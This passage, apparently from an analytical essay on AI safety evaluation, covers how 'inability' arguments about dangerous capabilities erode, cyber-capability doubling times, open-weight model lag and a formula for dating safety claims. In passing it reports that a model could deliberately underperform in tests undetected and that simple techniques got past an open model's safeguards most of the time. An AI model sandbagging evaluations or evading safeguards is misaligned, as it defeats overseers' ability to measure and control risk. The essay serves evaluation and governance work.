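The result depends most on how quickly efficiency improves. Tadepalli combines four estimates of this rate, including the 3-fold yearly fall in running costs that Gundlach and colleagues found. The lowest, about 9% a year, covers only the part of past progress that doesn't depend on the size of the training run. The return would be about 0.1 using only the lowest estimate and about 1.4 using only the highest.

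Tadepalli's model leaves out experiments, so it can't be used to settle the dispute over them. It includes only the computing that runs the AI researchers. Adding experiments as another required input would make an explosion harder to achieve. Tadepalli also leaves out the possibility that AI becomes much better than any person at choosing what to study, which might reduce the number of experiments needed.

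### What one company has seen so far

Companies can also look at their own progress. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at Google DeepMind, but found that AI was automating some parts of the work, with people still involved. A month later, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Kavukcuoglu was referring to AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors.

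These statements are in tension, but both could be true. If AI makes a fifth of the work ten times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project speeds up by only about 22%. Staff would notice the change in that fifth, but an overall gain of 22% could be hard to separate from the effects of hiring more people or buying more processors. Things may also have changed between October and the end of November.

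Slow overall progress could be explained by limited computing for experiments or by continued reliance on people, who Google reports are still involved. A company could test these explanations by giving some research teams more computing and others more AI researchers, then comparing how much faster each group progressed. Ho and Whitfill called for experiments on this question in November 2025 because they thought the existing debate rested on weak data and assumptions.

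## How fast have such barriers fallen, and when should a claim expire?

A bottleneck argument can be sound when a developer publishes it and wrong a year later. The missing step can become achievable in five ways, and each leaves different evidence.

| How the barrier erodes | What to measure |
|---|---|
| The model learns to perform the step | Each new model's score on the same test, with the same tools and budget |
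| Users learn the step with the model's help | How long novices take to learn it, and whether they can still do it without the model |
| The step becomes cheap to buy | The lowest price at which a service or another model performs it |
| Someone finds a route that avoids the step | Real attacks and red-team exercises that succeed without it |
| More people acquire what the step requires | How many people have the skill, the equipment or a capable model they can download |

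A developer that only repeats its own capability tests will notice when its model learns the step, but may miss the other changes. The most detailed record of all five changes comes from cyberattacks, because testers can let a model attack simulated networks without harming anyone.

### Cyberattacks from 2024 to 2026

When Goemans and colleagues published their inability template for cyberattacks in November 2024, they noted that language models had not led to any new kind of attack. They considered it speculative that future models would do so, or that AI systems would pose a threat by acting on their own rather than assisting a person. They also thought it very unlikely that models at the time could deliberately underperform in tests.

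The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the length of the security tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth a year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April, then performed well above both trends.

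Only six of the institute's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so these tasks can't measure how much further its ability extends. Lyptus Research, a separate group, used 291 tasks and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

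OpenAI's own risk ratings changed just as quickly. In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity, the level below "Critical". On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model still in development. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of new test results.

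A model can reach the Critical level in either of two ways:

- Without human help, it finds unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and develops working ways to exploit them.
- Given only a broad goal, it devises a new kind of attack on well-defended targets and carries it out from start to finish.

OpenAI confirmed the classification on 1 September. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark for exploiting known flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, the company built a second test from 20 recent ones. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and discovered two unknown flaws during the test. In expert-led trials, it also broke through the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

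Two days later OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI could no longer argue that the model was incapable, so it relied on refusals, monitoring and restricted access to the most advanced security features. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests meant to get around its restrictions, compared with 59% for Sol.

Of the three assumptions from November 2024, the one about AI systems acting on their own has clearly failed. The one about deliberate underperformance has too, at least when testers ask for it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra could underperform in tests undetected when instructed to. The assumption about new kinds of attack may still hold, since most of OpenAI's published evidence concerns finding and exploiting flaws, which attackers have always done.

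### Lower prices and a way round the hard part

Some of these barriers have weakened even against models that were not the best available. Goemans and colleagues' template lets a developer rule out an attack if the AI system is bad at either finding flaws or exploiting them. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, describe a way to attack without finding a new flaw. They tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. The model worked out the flaws from the fixes and built working attacks on six Firefox releases.

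Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that each attack cost roughly $1,000. The data analyst in the template's example had the same total budget, although the analyst's target was critical infrastructure rather than a browser. A developer who relied on a model's low score at finding flaws would have missed this route.

Prices have also fallen for ordinary security tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compares Claude Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later. On tasks that both solved every time, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek $0.28, about a 45th as much.

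### How long one company's claim protects anyone

One company's model being unable to perform a step protects people only while attackers have no other model that can. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores behind Barry's October estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cyber skills. The open-weight GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mythos Preview, also from April, scored 165, and the leaders in October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 171. Some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

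Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in August, only four or five months after the models it resembled, so part of the lag built up after that release, while no better open model appeared. Two government bodies found similar gaps for its predecessor, GLM-5.2. AISI estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model, released in June, matched the cyber skills of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February.

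Holding a model back can give defenders time to find flaws before attackers have similar tools. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. About five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that anyone could download Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which had similarly strong cyber skills. In the paper's tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64–100% of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the AI Security Institute had also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of earlier open models.

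A company that withholds a dangerous capability may protect people for about half a year after the first closed model acquires it, because open models trail closed ones by six to seven months. In that time, the length of task that the best models can complete grows 2.4-fold to 2.8-fold if it doubles every 4.7 months. If the lag holds, an open model comparable to Astra will appear around March or April 2027.

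It could take longer. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed only 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. But Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* interprets a joint warning from the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance as a sign that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep these capabilities from malicious users.

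The spread of a capability doesn't show how much harm will follow. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a run of critical software flaws in October 2026 as the point when AI's cyber risks began to materialise, but also treats the surge of people and money going into repairs as a sign that defences are working. A bottleneck argument may never have suited ordinary cybercrime, most of which "isn't bottlenecked by any one task" (Saxe, *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*).

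### Did inability arguments fail on schedule?

In early 2025 Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, predicted that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* quotes the prediction and explains the reasoning: models would become able to do dangerous things, so developers would have to show that their safeguards worked rather than that their models were incapable.

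For known biological and chemical weapons, the arguments failed within months. In May 2025, Anthropic stopped ruling out that its models could help people with basic training, and in June, OpenAI's models were approaching its High threshold for biology. But neither company had shown that its models could enable a novice to complete the work.

In cybersecurity, the prediction was about right for OpenAI's High level, which the company applied to a model in February 2026. The Critical level took about six months longer. The evidence of ability was also much more direct here, because Astra found and exploited real flaws.

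Shlegeris was too pessimistic about novel weapons. Anthropic was still making an inability argument for them in November 2026, though with more difficulty than before. Arguments that models can't act covertly have also lasted longer than Shlegeris predicted, but they are harder to defend because Astra can underperform without being detected. Shlegeris was right that inability arguments would get weaker, and right about the timing in the two areas where developers had the most tests.

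### Barriers that have lasted

Laboratory work has remained a barrier for longer than test scores suggested. Researchers released Lab-Bench, a benchmark of practical biology questions, in July 2024. By September, according to Transformer, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% at correcting errors in laboratory instructions, close to the 79% that experts scored with internet access. But in the Active Site trial the next year, far fewer novices with a model completed the core laboratory tasks than forecasters had expected.

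Open-ended judgement has also improved slowly. Mantell and Stewart describe an experiment in which six leading models attempted 11 tasks from Epoch AI's own work. The best closed models did well at coding and data analysis, but none reliably met Epoch's standards, and they struggled to design informative experiments and interpret the results. By contrast, the best models took six months to go from struggling with a difficult video game to winning over 90% of runs at its basic level.

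Even within cybersecurity, progress has been uneven. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' security skills, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the hardest category. Their scores for evading detection were almost the same, at 52% and 51%. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's Critical rating. The two companies may mean different things by "hardened", or OpenAI's experts may have got the model to perform better.

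When a barrier falls in software, that is weak evidence that a physical one will fall soon. A model that attacks a program gets a clear result within seconds and can try again for very little money. A biology experiment may take days and give an ambiguous result, and few automated laboratories exist to speed it up. People can also copy software for free, so one group's success can reach everyone within hours, while each new laboratory needs its own equipment, materials and trained staff.

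But the two kinds of barrier are related. The reasoning that helps a model find a flaw in a program may also help it work out why an experiment failed, and bad advice from models explained many of the failures in the Active Site trial. A sudden jump in cyber skills is therefore a good reason to repeat the biology tests early, though not to assume their results.

### Putting a date on a claim

The claim "Our model cannot help people attack well-defended systems" has no end date and doesn't specify who the people are or what resources they have. A version that can expire might read, "Until 30 June 2027, no one with $1,000, four weeks and no security training will be able to break into a well-defended system using this model or any model they can download."

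The budget should be stated in money rather than processor hours or tokens, because the same $1,000 will buy more help next year. The claim should also cover other companies' models if the developer wants to conclude that the attack won't happen.

To choose the date, a developer can use the measured rate of change, much as one can estimate how long a gap in computing will last. Let H be the length of task the model can complete reliably, D the length at which it becomes dangerous and d the doubling time in months. The claim should last no longer than:

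t = d × (log₂(D/H) − e − j) − m

Here e is the number of doublings that better elicitation might add, j is an allowance for a sudden jump, and m is the number of months the developer needs to repeat the tests and add safeguards.

Suppose a model reliably completes one-hour tasks and the danger begins at 16-hour tasks, which is four doublings away. Lyptus Research's results suggest that e is about 1.8 doublings, because the length of task GPT-5.3 Codex could complete rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when testers gave it ten million tokens instead of two million. Suppose also that the developer allows one doubling for a jump and needs three months to respond.

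| Doubling time | No margin | Allowing for elicitation | And for a jump | And for time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 32 months | 17.6 months | 9.6 months | 6.6 months |
| 4.7 months | 18.8 months | 10.3 months | 5.6 months | 2.6 months |

The task lengths and allowances are invented, but the doubling times are the AI Security Institute's estimates from November 2025 and February 2026. A developer who used the earlier estimate and no margin would have set the claim to expire after more than two and a half years. With the later estimate and all the margins, the claim should expire in less than three months. If the formula gives zero or less, the developer already needs safeguards.

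The calculation requires a test that the best models still partly fail. Once a model solves every task, H is unknown and the claim should expire. Biology has no comparable doubling time, so a developer has little basis for setting a biology claim to expire later than the next model release.

Some events should reopen a claim before its date:

- The developer updates the model, even without giving it a new name. A later version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, although no model had ever completed it before.
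- Another company releases open weights that pass the test.
- The price of the step falls below the actor's budget.
- A red team or a real attacker succeeds without the step.
- Testers discover that the model was holding back.
- Somebody steals the model or finds a reliable way around its safeguards.

Goemans and colleagues want developers to have a revision protocol ready for such events. But they warn that harm may occur before anyone notices the change, and that companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. An expiry date helps with the second problem because the developer must produce new evidence to keep relying on the claim. It helps much less once people have copied an open-weight model.

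### Warning levels before the threshold

Even a dated claim usually covers only whether the model has crossed the threshold. A June 2026 proposal would add intermediate warning levels. Developers would keep thresholds such as Anthropic's CB-2, which covers novel weapons, as red lines, but would also respond when a model made a particular bottleneck substantially easier to overcome.

The case for these levels starts from an imbalance in the evidence. A developer can conclude that a model hasn't crossed CB-2 by pointing to a single missing or uncertain part, but showing that it has would require evidence close to the complete development of a weapon, which nobody can ethically test. Partial evidence will therefore tend to lead to "not crossed", even if everyone acts in good faith. Under the proposal, developers would decide in advance what partial evidence would trigger which protections. They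 could use results they can collect, such as how quickly participants finish a task or how often people have to correct the model.

For instance, Anthropic could have promised to strengthen its safeguards if generalists with a model did as well as specialists at planning a crop's defence. The September exercise might have met that condition, but it had too few teams to rule out a real difference between the two groups.

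The main objection to the proposal is that such levels are hard to measure. Even in a trial as large as Active Site's, a warning level that required a statistically significant benefit would have missed a real doubling of the odds of success about two times in three. Larger trials would be more reliable, but they would fall even further behind new releases. Making one step easier may also add little to the overall risk if another step remains as hard as before.

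Developers could reverse the burden of proof by adding protections unless a trial rules out a large effect. The Active Site trial would have called for protections under this rule, because its results did not rule one out. The rule would cause more false alarms, especially after small trials, which can rule out very little.
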